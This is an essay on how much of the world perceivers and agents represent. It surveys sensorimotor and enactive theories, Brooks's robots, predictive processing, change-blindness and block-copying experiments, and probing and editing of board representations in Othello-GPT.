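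Other contingencies depend on the object. Suppose someone looks at the middle of a long straight line and moves their eyes along it. The line's image still falls on the same receptors, so the stimulation does not change. If the eyes move upwards instead, the image falls on different receptors and bends, because the retina is curved. A Marr-style system would have to correct this distortion before it could register that the line is straight. O'Regan and Noë point out that the lack of change when the eyes move along the line is enough to identify it, and would be even if the fibres of the optic nerve were in random order. A probe trained on the activity at a single moment would have to learn the scrambled code before it could detect the line.

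Mastering these laws is a practical skill, and few people could put them into words. O'Regan and Noë compare this skill to a missile guidance system tracking an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target's image shifts right, and a working system adjusts for this. In a broken system, the camera may still register the image, but the system no longer uses it properly. To be aware of what they see, a person must also use this skill in thought, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation can follow the car ahead without noticing that it is red.

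### The world as an outside memory

O'Regan and Noë use an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay to explain why a scene looks so detailed when people store so little of it. A blind person holds a bottle without moving their hand. The skin adapts, and after a while very little sensation comes from the glass. The person still feels a whole bottle because their brain is tuned to what would happen if the hand moved. Sliding it slightly would produce the feel of smooth glass, moving it up would bring it to the narrower neck, and moving it down would bring it to the rough edge of the paper label. On their account, seeing a bottle works the same way, with eye movements in place of hand movements.

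On this account, people sense a detailed scene because they can look at any part of it when they need to, not because they have stored the detail. The outside world serves as their memory. They believe they see the whole scene because every part they check is there, much as a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door. Sudden changes also attract attention automatically, so people feel that they would notice if anything happened. O'Regan and Noë point out that ordinary memory lacks this feature, since nothing alerts you when you forget a Latin noun overnight.

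The argument explains how a scene could look detailed to someone who stores little of it, but it does not show that people do store little, since a refrigerator light that was always on would look the same. To show that, O'Regan and Noë rely on experiments, especially those on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene. They also describe a study by Nazir and O'Regan in which people learned three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters. Each symbol vanished as soon as the eyes moved. People needed hundreds of trials to tell the symbols apart, and afterwards they often failed to recognise them as little as half a degree from the learned position. They had evidently not formed the position-independent description of shape that Marr's last stage should produce. But the procedure was extremely irritating, and the result may reveal more about learning under odd conditions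 than about ordinary sight. O'Regan and Noë present their evidence as support for a general framework, which they do not think any experiment can test directly.

O'Regan and Noë's denial of inner representations is also weaker than it first appears. In the main article, they reject any pictorial or three-dimensional copy of the world in the brain. In their reply to critics, who had cited many cases of stored visual information, they agree that the visual system stores information that influences behaviour, and that the brain must represent the laws of sensorimotor contingency. They also accept traces of earlier input, which some critics had argued are necessary for registering the effect of a movement. They still reject Marr's claim that the function of vision is to turn the retinal image into a model of the scene, and they deny that having a representation amounts to seeing. They point out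 that the retina already holds an excellent image, which doesn't by itself make anyone see.

A successful probe of the visual system could count against the claim that people get by without a detailed, unified model of the scene, which is the claim that matters for how much an agent represents. It would not refute the broader sensorimotor theory of what seeing is.

### Enactivism

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term *enactive* in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. In their view, an organism brings forth a world that has meaning for it by acting, rather than finding a ready-made world and representing it. Rafiee and Sutton explain that enactivists often base this view on *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself. For example, a bacterium has to keep its metabolism going. That need makes sugar significant to it and sets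 a standard by which its swimming towards sugar can succeed or fail.

O'Regan and Noë cite the work of Varela, Thompson and Rosch as a related approach, but they do not require a perceiver to be alive. They say a robot would have at least primitive visual experiences if it had mastered the sensorimotor contingencies and used that mastery to deal with the world in a thoughtful, adaptable way. For enactivists who base meaning on self-maintenance, such a robot might have every relevant skill and still lack a point of view from which anything matters.

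In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make the more radical claim that basic minds, those that perceive and act without language, have no representational content. A state has content if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin accept that states inside an animal vary with states of the world, but they deny that this gives those states content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, and a forester can use it to tell the age, but the rings are neither accurate nor inaccurate. Hutto and Myin think content arises only with language and the social practices that go with it.

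### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks reached a version of these ideas by building robots. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, rejects the usual design, in which a perception unit sends a representation to a planning unit, which sends a plan to the motors. He instead divides the robot's control system into layers, one for each activity, and connects each layer directly to the sensors and motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places and steered towards them. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the lower ones did not depend on them. Robots of this kind worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

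None of the robots had a central map, but to reach a distant place after swerving around a chair, a robot had to keep track of how far and in which direction it had moved. This small amount of information served a single activity, so the robots are a better example of sparse representation than of no representation. They also don't contradict the result of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents with long and varied goals.

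Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agrees that a creature whose senses are tuned to the properties its tasks depend on can cope with fairly complicated surroundings without concepts. But he thinks there is a limit to what can be done this way, and that Brooks overestimates how much intelligence is possible within it.

### Which of these claims a probe can test

The accounts so far contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that an agent stores little, that what it stores is tied to action, and that it represents nothing.

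Whether a representation is tied to action is independent of how much of the world it covers. Suppose an agent facing seven closed boxes stores what it would see if it opened each one. Each item describes the result of an action, but together they give the position of every object, so the representation is complete. Another agent might store only the room coordinates of one object, such as a watch, which is a sparse representation that isn't tied to any particular action. Reinforcement learning researchers have formalised the first agent's approach as *predictive state representations*, which describe the current state entirely by what the agent would observe after various actions. Rafiee and Sutton list these among the methods that capture part of the enactive link between action and perception. Predictive state representations can carry as much information as a belief state, so sensorimotor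 knowledge need not be sparse.

Pengi, a 1987 program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice blocks at bees. It kept track of things by their role in what it was doing, such as the bee it was chasing, rather than giving each bee a permanent name and position. When the penguin began to chase another bee, the same internal marker referred to the new one.

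Researchers can test whether an agent stores little by probing for facts that its current task does not need, as Tang and colleagues did with their global probes. To test whether a representation is tied to action, they might give the agent two different tasks in the same world state. If a probe for the position of the watch works during one task and fails during the other, the encoding depends on the task. If it works during both, the agent has something closer to a neutral record. In Pengi, a probe for "the bee I am chasing" should succeed and a probe for "bee number 4" should fail. Researchers could then intervene on what the probe found to see whether the program's moves depend on it.

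Probes and interventions alone cannot settle Hutto and Myin's claim. A probe can show that activations vary with a fact about the world, and an intervention can show that this variation influences behaviour, but Hutto and Myin accept that both can happen in minds without content. Even a probe that recovered all seven boxes perfectly would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what makes a correlation a representation. Researchers would first have to specify an observable difference that content makes, such as the system's ability to detect and correct its own errors about the world. They could test for that, but Hutto and Myin might reject the criterion.

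### Absent and abstract things

All these accounts are most convincing when the things that matter are in front of the agent. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, call some other tasks *representation-hungry*. Some, such as planning next year's holiday, involve things that are absent, do not exist or might have happened. Others depend on properties with no common physical sign. Paintings, coins and old letters can all be valuable, for example, but they share no shape or colour that a simple sensor could detect. In both kinds of task, no sensory signal seems able to replace an internal state that represents the relevant thing or property.

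O'Regan and Noë's theory avoids part of this objection because it covers only perception. They distinguish seeing a book on the table from knowing about a book in the next room. Blinking or moving the head changes the input from the book on the table (*bodiliness*), and a sudden movement of that book draws the viewer's attention (*grabbiness*). Neither is true of the book next door, so awareness of it is closer to thought, and their theory of seeing does not have to explain it. Hutto and Myin accept that language involves content, so they can reply that people use it to reason about absent and abstract things. Others reply that sketches, models and written words can stand in for what is absent, which lets people treat it with the skills they use for things in view.

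These replies defend the accounts as accounts of perception but drop the claim that they cover thinking in general. A stand-in is a representation, even if it is on paper. The objection is strongest when the information is no longer available in the world or in a stand-in. Someone can open Box 1 to see what is in it now, but they cannot find out where the watch was yesterday by looking. If past events left no traces and the agent has no external record of them, it has to store such facts itself.

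### Dreams and imagery

Dreams raise a related problem because people see scenes in them with hardly any input from the outside world. Several critics of O'Regan and Noë took this as evidence that the brain builds internal representations in dreams, and therefore probably in normal vision too.

O'Regan and Noë reply that something can look like a picture without a picture in the brain, just as letters can appear on a computer screen without little letters in the electronics. They also say that experience requires knowledge of how movements would change the input, which a sleeper still has, but does not require action. They accept that brain activity is sufficient for dreams, but predict that dreams differ systematically from waking sight because a dreamer cannot look around to check how things are. For example, the writing on a sign tends to change each time the dreamer looks at it.

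If people normally rely on the world to keep details in place, we should expect writing in dreams to be unstable. But O'Regan and Noë took this observation from a personal communication by the dream researcher Stephen LaBerge, and they say they could not establish their prediction. Their concession also creates a difficulty for their account. When a dreamer turns around and finds a new part of the room, the brain has to generate that part itself, which seems to require some internal model of what rooms contain, even if the model retains few details from one moment to the next.

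### Predictive processing

Theories of *predictive processing* put such a model at the centre of perception. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction fails. In a simple version, let x be the input, μ the brain's current estimate of what is causing it, and g(μ) the input that those causes would produce. The system tries to reduce

π(x − g(μ))²,

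where π, the *precision*, measures how much weight the error deserves. The system can reduce the error by changing μ, which amounts to revising what it perceives. It can also move, which changes x. In *active inference*, a version associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, perception and action therefore serve the same objective.

On one reading, this brings back the detailed inner model. A system that has to predict everything that reaches its eyes would benefit from representing far more than its task requires, much as the networks of Shai and colleagues kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token. Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who raised the objection about representation-hungry tasks, resists this reading in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). He argues that the predictions serve action, and that the brain adjusts the precision it assigns to prediction errors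 to suit what it is doing. Errors assigned low precision have little influence, so the brain need not model their causes well. In Clark's example, a fielder can get to where a high ball will land by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate. The brain has to predict and control only this relation, and doesn't have to calculate the ball's path through the air.

Clark calls such states *action-oriented representations*. They are about the world and can be wrong, but the agent can use them to act without first building a neutral description. His proposal therefore fits the claims that agents store little and that what they store is tied to action, but it contradicts Hutto and Myin's claim that basic minds have no content. It also weakens the inference from prediction to a detailed model. Low precision allows a model to be wrong about input that doesn't matter at the moment, much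 as value equivalence allows a model to be wrong about whatever its set of value functions ignores. How much detail remains depends on how the brain sets the precisions, which the general theory does not specify.

### Whether the accounts apply to language models

Long before modern language models, the philosopher Ned Block raised an objection to O'Regan and Noë's account. He argued that the visual contingencies of a paralysed and almost blind person would be simple enough to program into a laptop, which, on their account, would then have to share that person's visual experience. O'Regan and Noë replied that a laptop storing the rules would not have mastered them, because mastery means being familiar with how input varies with the movements of one's own body. By this standard, a text-only language model lacks this mastery even though it can describe in detail how a coin looks as it turns.

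Several enactivists reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. Anthony Chemero's 2023 article is titled *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against three conditions for autonomous agency. A model fails the first because its own activity does not produce or maintain it, and the second because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the third because it is not the lasting source of its interaction with the environment. They call it a "library-that-talks". These arguments concern whether a model is an agent of the kind that living things are, and a system could fail all three conditions and still keep an exact record of seven boxes.

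Other critics focus on language. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a model of those patterns can write like a person without having mental capacities or even modelling them. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that those who credit models with human linguistic abilities wrongly assume that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data can contain all of it. Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, objects that he knows nobody who holds either view. Whoever is right, the box texts avoid the problem because each contains everything needed for the answer in a few sentences. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model tracks the described situation, which they cannot settle by appealing to usage patterns alone.

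Rafiee and Sutton focus on how systems learn, and take from Goddu and colleagues the example of a system that has only watched traffic lights. It can predict the sequence of colours but cannot work out how to intervene when the light breaks down. This resembles the earlier point that two causal diagrams can fit the same transition probabilities. Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning is closer to enactive ideas, though not equivalent to them, because an agent acts and learns from the results. They group language models with systems that imitate human data and need external signals to evaluate their outputs. That description fits models that have only learned to predict text, but fits less well once developers also train them by reinforcement learning, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe. Text also contains many second-hand reports of what happened when somebody intervened.

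Philosophers outside the enactive tradition, such as Chalmers (2023) in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, are somewhat sceptical that consciousness or understanding requires senses and a body. Language models are criticised for lacking both, but Chalmers adds that this objection applies less and less to current systems, since developers also train models on images and train others to control robots or bodies in virtual worlds. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that robots controlled by such models bring the technology much closer to embodied approaches, but consider it too early to judge the results.

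Some models act only through text and software. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Etzioni argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that research on complete agents does not need robots. When a language model can run commands, there are lawful relations between its actions and its input. For example, if it deletes a file and then lists the folder, the name is gone. These relations are sensorimotor contingencies if "movement" can mean any output that changes what comes back. O'Regan and Noë partly support this broad reading, since they count shifts of attention as exploration even when no muscle moves, but they insist that the feel of perception depends on the body.

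Their own test for perception gives a less favourable result. When another program changes a file, a typical language-model agent receives nothing until it runs a command to check, so the file has no grabbiness. The agent also doesn't make the continual small movements that change a person's view of a book on the table. The file is more like the book in the next room. The agent can check it, but until then it has only what it remembers or what its context contains.

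This difference matters less for what an agent represents than it does for consciousness. An agent that can reopen a file does not need to store its contents, whether or not opening the file counts as perception. Nor does a model need to store text that stays in its context, since it can consult that text again at every step, much as a person looks back at a scene. Ordinary conversation gives a model fewer ways to check again. It can ask someone what is in Box 1, but the answer depends on that person's memory and willingness to reply, whereas an agent with access to the box can reopen it.

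## Experiments on what people store while they look and act

An agent that can look again does not have to store much, but people might store more than they have to. To find out how much they store, psychologists have mostly either changed something in a scene and asked whether people noticed, or given people a task to do with their hands and recorded where they looked. The early results suggested that people keep very little. Later memory tests found that they keep considerably more, and much of the disagreement is about what it means when someone misses a change.

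### Changes hidden by a flicker

When an object changes, it normally produces a brief motion signal that draws attention to the spot. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, removed this cue with blank screens. The display alternated between a photograph and a version in which one object had changed colour, moved or disappeared. Each picture appeared twice in a row, for 240 milliseconds each time, and a grey blank of 80 milliseconds followed each showing. The cycle continued until the viewer pressed a key and described the change, or until a minute had passed. O'Regan and Noë later relied on results from experiments like this one in their sensorimotor account.

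In each experiment, ten people viewed 48 photographs of real scenes. Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Rensink and colleagues classed an object as of *central interest* if at least three of the five mentioned it, and of *marginal interest* if none did. Viewers needed 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object and 10.9 seconds for a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered a larger area. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find. Without the blanks, viewers needed only 0.9 seconds, whether the object was central or marginal.

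Rensink and colleagues tested whether people were slow to find the changes because 240 milliseconds is too short to fix a picture in memory, which takes about 400. They showed each picture without interruption for 560 milliseconds, but people found the changes hardly any faster. They also tested whether the flicker made objects hard to see, by showing viewers a word before the pictures began. Viewers found the change much faster when the word named the object that would change, which means they could see the object well enough despite the flicker. A word naming some other object did not help.

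Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in an object they are attending to. On their account, the next picture overwrites information about unattended objects, and an object can be overwritten again as soon as attention leaves it. This conclusion concerns both how much information people take in and how long they keep it. The experiments directly show only that people could not use the earlier picture to find the change quickly.

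### A different person after the door

People may not engage with photographs on a screen as they do with the real world, so Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, replaced a person in the middle of a conversation. An experimenter with a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two men carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. The door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second while the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who continued the conversation. The two differed in clothing, voice and height.

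Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change. All seven were students of about the experimenters' age, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people pay attention to the individual features of members of their own social group but mainly register an outsider's category. They repeated the experiment with the same two men dressed as construction workers and 12 students as pedestrians. Four students noticed the change and five did not. The other three claimed to have noticed, but only after being asked directly, and they could not accurately describe any difference between the men. One student who missed the change explained that she had seen only a construction worker, not an individual.

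Her answer describes a state abstraction. It does not matter for giving directions which construction worker is asking, so she could represent the two men as one person without doing the task any worse. The experiments included only 27 pedestrians, too few to show much about how the effect varies between groups, but they do show that people can look at someone and talk to them without noticing that they have been replaced by someone else. Simons and Ambinder (2005) similarly conclude from the wider research that attention may be necessary for detecting a change but may not be sufficient.

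### Copying a pattern of blocks

Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995), in *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, used a copying task to study what people choose to remember, which missed changes don't reveal. Participants saw a model made of eight coloured blocks, a supply of loose blocks and an empty workspace, and had to copy the model as quickly as possible. Nobody told them how much to memorise. A device recorded their eye movements as they worked.

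Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, report the results for seven people who moved the blocks on a computer screen. They distinguish four ways of moving a block, according to where the person looks:

| Order of looks | Time per block | Remembered without a separate look |
|---|---|---|
| model, loose block, model, workspace | 3.0 s | nothing |
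| loose block, model, workspace | 2.5 s | colour |
| model, loose block, workspace | 2.0 s | position |
| loose block, workspace | 1.5 s | colour and position |

All seven participants used the slowest method most often. They apparently looked at the model once to see which colour they needed and again to see where the block went, although they could have learned both the first time. They rarely used the fastest method before the last block or two. Ballard and colleagues compare the direction of gaze to a pointer in a computer's memory. In their video-game example, a pointer stands for whichever bee is chasing the penguin. Gaze similarly picks out "this block", so the person need not store a list of blocks with their colours and coordinates.

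People might also have taken the second look without needing it, since their eyes move faster than their hands and have time to spare. To test this, Ballard and colleagues made all the blocks one colour, so that people needed less information but made the same hand movements. Looks at the model fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per block, and people copied whole parts of the pattern without checking. People therefore seem to have needed most of the looks for the task.

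### When looking costs more

If people look back at the model because looking is easier than remembering, they should look back less often when looking becomes harder. Pelz (1995), in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, tested nine people with the model close to the workspace and then with it about 70 degrees away, so that they had to turn their head and body to see it. The greater distance added about 0.4 seconds to each look. On average, people looked at the model 1.43 times per block when it was close and 1.17 times when it was far away, and eight of the nine looked less often.

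The reduction is real but small. Nobody copied large parts of the pattern from memory, even though Pelz had found that people could memorise several blocks when they had to. Remembering evidently takes effort too, and people seem to have weighed it against the effort of turning around.

However, eye movements are an imperfect guide to what someone needs to know. In another experiment, Pelz arranged the model's blocks in a single row, which made the position of the next block obvious. As expected, the four participants looked at the model less overall, but they looked at it more often between picking up a block and putting it down, when they apparently had nothing left to find out. Pelz suggests that they may already have been thinking about the next block, or that checking the model was as easy as using the half-finished copy.

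Ballard and colleagues also tested what people retained from earlier looks. While three participants were moving their eyes towards the model, the computer sometimes changed the colour of a block they had not copied yet. If the next block to copy changed when they were about to choose a loose block, they looked at the model for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual. If they were already holding the matching block, they looked for 129 milliseconds longer. They had apparently kept the colour in memory once they needed it to find where the block belonged.

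In most cases they did not notice the change, but they still looked for a neighbouring block of the colour they were holding and put theirs in the corresponding place. They were using a stored colour to guide their eyes and hands, although they could not have reported that the model had changed. This result comes from only three people, but it is an early reason not to treat what someone reports as a full account of what they have stored.

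### A brick that changes size in the hand

Triesch, Ballard and colleagues (2003), in *What you see is what you need*, varied when a feature mattered while keeping the objects and movements almost the same. Their 59 participants wore a virtual reality headset and sorted bricks, either 8 or 10 centimetres tall, onto two conveyor belts. Devices on the thumb and index finger let them feel the bricks. In one move out of ten, a brick changed height on its way to the belt, usually while the participant's eyes were jumping ahead to where it would go. The participants did not know this could happen, but the experimenters told them the software was new and asked them to report anything unusual.

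Each participant followed one of three sorting rules:

| Rule | When height matters | People | Never reported a change during the task | Never reported one, by final questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take bricks from front to back; put all on the near belt | never | 17 | 88% | 53% |
| Take tall bricks first; put all on the near belt | when choosing a brick | 22 | 45% | 27% |
| Take tall bricks first and put them on the near belt; put short ones on the far belt | when choosing a brick and when placing it | 20 | 5% | 5% |

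Both groups in the last two rows had to judge the height of each brick before picking it up, but people who no longer needed the height afterwards missed many more changes. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in where the two groups were looking when the brick changed. Some people missed a change even while their eyes were following the brick.

Triesch and colleagues conclude that people extract a feature "just in time", when the current step of a task requires it. This is the on-demand computation of the boxes example, except that people consult the visible world instead of stored text. The researchers cannot rule out the simpler explanation that a more complicated rule makes people more alert to everything. To separate the two, they suggest making the task harder in a way unrelated to the bricks' features. If alertness explains the result, people should notice more height changes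 in that harder task too.

People using the middle rule may have missed the change because they forgot the brick's original height after picking it up. They may equally well have remembered it but never measured the new height, since nothing depended on it. Only the first explanation involves a failure to store information.

### Why a missed change does not show an empty memory

To notice a change, a person has to store the old version, take in the new one, keep both long enough, and compare them. If any step fails, the result looks the same because the person reports no change. Triesch and colleagues list five explanations for missed changes that Daniel Simons had proposed. The new information may overwrite the old. The first impression may persist while the person ignores what follows. The two may blend into a memory with features of each. The person may have stored nothing, or may have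 stored both versions without comparing them.

Only one of the five explanations is that the person stored nothing. Asking people whether anything changed can't distinguish between these explanations, because the question tests one way of using the information, and a person may have stored information that they can't use in that way. For much the same reason, a failed probe does not show that a network lacks a fact.

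Mitroff, Simons and Levin (2004), in *Nothing compares 2 views*, tested memory directly by asking people to recognise the objects from before and after a change, as well as asking whether anything had changed. People who missed the change still had information about both objects on the same trial, so they had apparently failed to compare the two. The result shows that people can miss a change even when they have stored the object that changed. It does not show that they stored either object in detail, because recognising an object among alternatives requires less detail than describing it from memory.

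Eye movements provide another test that does not depend on what people report, but the results differ. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Object and Scene Memory* describes experiments in which an object in a scene moved. People looked more often and for longer at both the object and its old location, whether or not they had noticed the change. The extra looks at the old location are hard to explain unless people had stored where the object used to be. Triesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that people looked at a changed brick for about a third of a second longer when they noticed the change, but for no extra time when they missed it. Perhaps people store location regardless of the task but do not do the same for the height of a brick, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

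### Memory for objects after attention has moved on

Rensink and colleagues predicted from the flicker experiments that an object loses its protection from overwriting once attention moves away. Hollingworth and Henderson (2002) tested this prediction in *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*. A computer tracked people's eyes as they looked around a picture of a scene, and changed a target object only after they had looked at it and moved their attention elsewhere. The change happened during an eye movement, which hides the motion signal as a blank screen does.

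In one experiment, the target changed into a different type of object or another example of the same type, as if a mug had become a bowl or a different mug. In a second experiment, the target became another example of the same type or was rotated. People detected these changes even though they were no longer attending to the target when it changed. Remembering only a category label such as "mug" would not have been enough, because the label stays the same when one mug replaces another or a mug is rotated, so people must have kept some of the object's visual detail.

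In later memory tests, the same people could also accurately distinguish the objects they had seen from objects of other types, other examples of the same type, and the same objects in other orientations. In a third experiment, people showed accurate memory of this kind while they were still viewing the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson conclude that people retain relatively detailed visual information about objects they have attended to.

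In *To see and remember*, Hollingworth, Williams and Henderson also replaced unattended objects with others of the same type. People often noticed the change only much later. This is strong evidence against overwriting, because they could notice the difference only if they still remembered the old object. The delay also helps explain the flicker results, since people may have a usable memory of an object but not consult it until they look at that object again.

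Võ and Wolfe (2012) cite evidence that people can remember objects in a scene for hours or even days after looking at them. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, people also seem to form lasting memories of distractors, the objects they happen to look at while searching for something else. These memories go beyond what the task needs, so the just-in-time account must be incomplete.

The block-copying task itself supplied some counter-evidence. Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) found that people used precise spatial memory to direct their eyes in one version of the task, and that their eye movements adapted to regularities in the arrangement in another. They contrast this with the common view that representations of scenes are sparse and abstract. Precise spatial memory is easy to reconcile with looking up a block's colour instead of remembering it, because a person must know where to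 look, and a good memory of the layout makes looking easier.

These findings are about objects that people had looked at. They give no reason to think that people store a whole scene in the same detail. A person who never looked at the railing in the background may have no memory of it to compare.

### Simplified mazes

A person planning a route has to predict what will happen along it, so planning might seem to require a fuller picture than copying or sorting. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a reduced version of the problem, which they call a *construal*. In a maze, a construal contains some of the obstacles and leaves out the rest. Its value is

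V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the plan that a person would make using construal c, U(π_c) is how well this plan works in the real maze, and C(c) is the cost of holding the construal in mind, which grows with the number of obstacles it contains.

Suppose a person planning a route through a maze loses 1 point for each obstacle they remember and 1 point for each step they take. One wall blocks the direct route. Anyone who leaves it out walks into a dead end and takes six extra steps, so remembering it loses 1 point but saves 6. A second wall stands in a corner far from any sensible route. Remembering it would lose 1 point without changing the plan, so the best construal omits it. The resulting picture of the maze is wrong but still leads to the right route, just as a value-equivalent model can be wrong about the world without harming the agent's decisions.

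Ho and colleagues had people navigate mazes on a screen and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the theory predicted, people reported more awareness of obstacles in the best construal, even though all the obstacles had been in plain view. Awareness ratings, like reports of changes, can miss stored information, because people may not remember thinking about an obstacle they stored. Ho and colleagues also used memory tests, which reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

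To find the best construal with this formula, a person would seem to have to compare plans made with different sets of obstacles, which is more work than planning once with the whole maze. A planner could instead build the construal while planning, as in the "just in time" world modelling of Chen and co-authors (2026). It can imagine moving towards the goal, look at what lies ahead on the imagined route, and add an obstacle only when the route meets it. It then never has to decide whether to leave out the wall in the far corner.

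### Storing or looking again

Ballard and colleagues take the copying results to show that people prefer to use as little memory as possible. *Boundedly Optimal Short-Term Remembering* (2015) recounts an objection by S. J. Payne and co-workers, who agreed that people use their surroundings but argued that they adapt how much they remember to the circumstances rather than always minimising it. Pelz's results fit this view better, because someone who always minimised memory would have kept looking just as often when the model was far away.

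Luo and Franchak (2022) list other factors that affect the balance between storing information and looking again, including how predictable the information is, how much time people have, how serious mistakes are and how hard the material is to memorise. No single experiment can therefore measure how much of a scene people store in general. The same person might store almost nothing about a pattern beside their hand and a lot about one they must cross the room to see.

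In these experiments, people appear to store only part of the scene in front of them, and they often look for a fact only when they need it. But they also keep visual details of things they have attended to, sometimes long after the task is over, and sometimes without being able to report that those details have changed. Most of the experiments left the scene in view, so people could easily look again. People would probably store more if they knew the scene was about to disappear.

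## Probing models trained on Othello and chess

The people in these experiments could nearly always look at the scene again. A network that reads a game as a list of moves never sees the board, so if its task depends on where the pieces are, it has to work that out from the moves. But the experimenter can compute the exact board after every move, which makes games a good test of how much of a world a network represents. In Othello, the board and the player about to move make up the whole world state.

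### The hidden board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but the colours depend on the order of play.

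In 2021, Toshniwal and co-workers trained a language model on lists of chess moves, and it learned to predict legal moves. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside the model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has too many possible games to memorise. They trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, only to predict the next move. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules, the starting position or any information about which squares are adjacent.

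The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

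They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white from the residual stream after each move. These are the lowest error rates that the probes reached at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Illegal top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% | 93.29% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% | 5.17% |

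On the network trained on random games, the non-linear probe misread about one square per board and the linear probe about 13. On the untrained network, the non-linear probe did hardly better than the linear one, so it was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced a non-linear representation of the board.

### Editing the board

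Li and colleagues edited this representation to test whether the network uses it. Suppose three adjacent squares in a row are empty, white and black, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Black may play on the empty square because the new disc would trap the white one. If an edit changes the white disc to black in the network's representation, the network should stop predicting that move, unless another line makes it legal.

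The edit works like training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and its input changes. If x is the activation vector, p(x) the probe's output and B′ the desired board, each step is

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's output is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. Li and colleagues edited the vectors at the last move in each of five successive layers, up to the final one.

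They tried this on 1,000 positions, changing one square in each. If the edited board allowed ten moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Judged against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board, and the average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is hard to explain if the network has learned only which moves tend to follow which others, since no game in its training data could have contained such a board. The network seems to have a general way of working out the legal moves from a board.

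### Mine and yours

The earlier probes had labelled each disc as black or white, which was an awkward way to describe the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, or about one wrong square in every four boards. With the black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75% and a non-linear one 98.7%.

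A little algebra shows why black and white labels hid a linear representation. For one occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the activations encode m and t linearly. A linear probe then computes a score am + bt + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

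- The two cases with a black disc give a + b + k and −a − b + k. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2k, must be positive.
- The two cases with a white disc give a − b + k and −a + b + k. Both must be negative, so their sum, which is also 2k, must be negative.

No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe presumably combined m and t in its hidden layer.

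The error rates fit this explanation fairly well. Over a whole game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore be wrong on slightly more than a quarter of all squares. The linear probe's error rate was almost exactly that on the untrained network, and only a little lower on the trained one.

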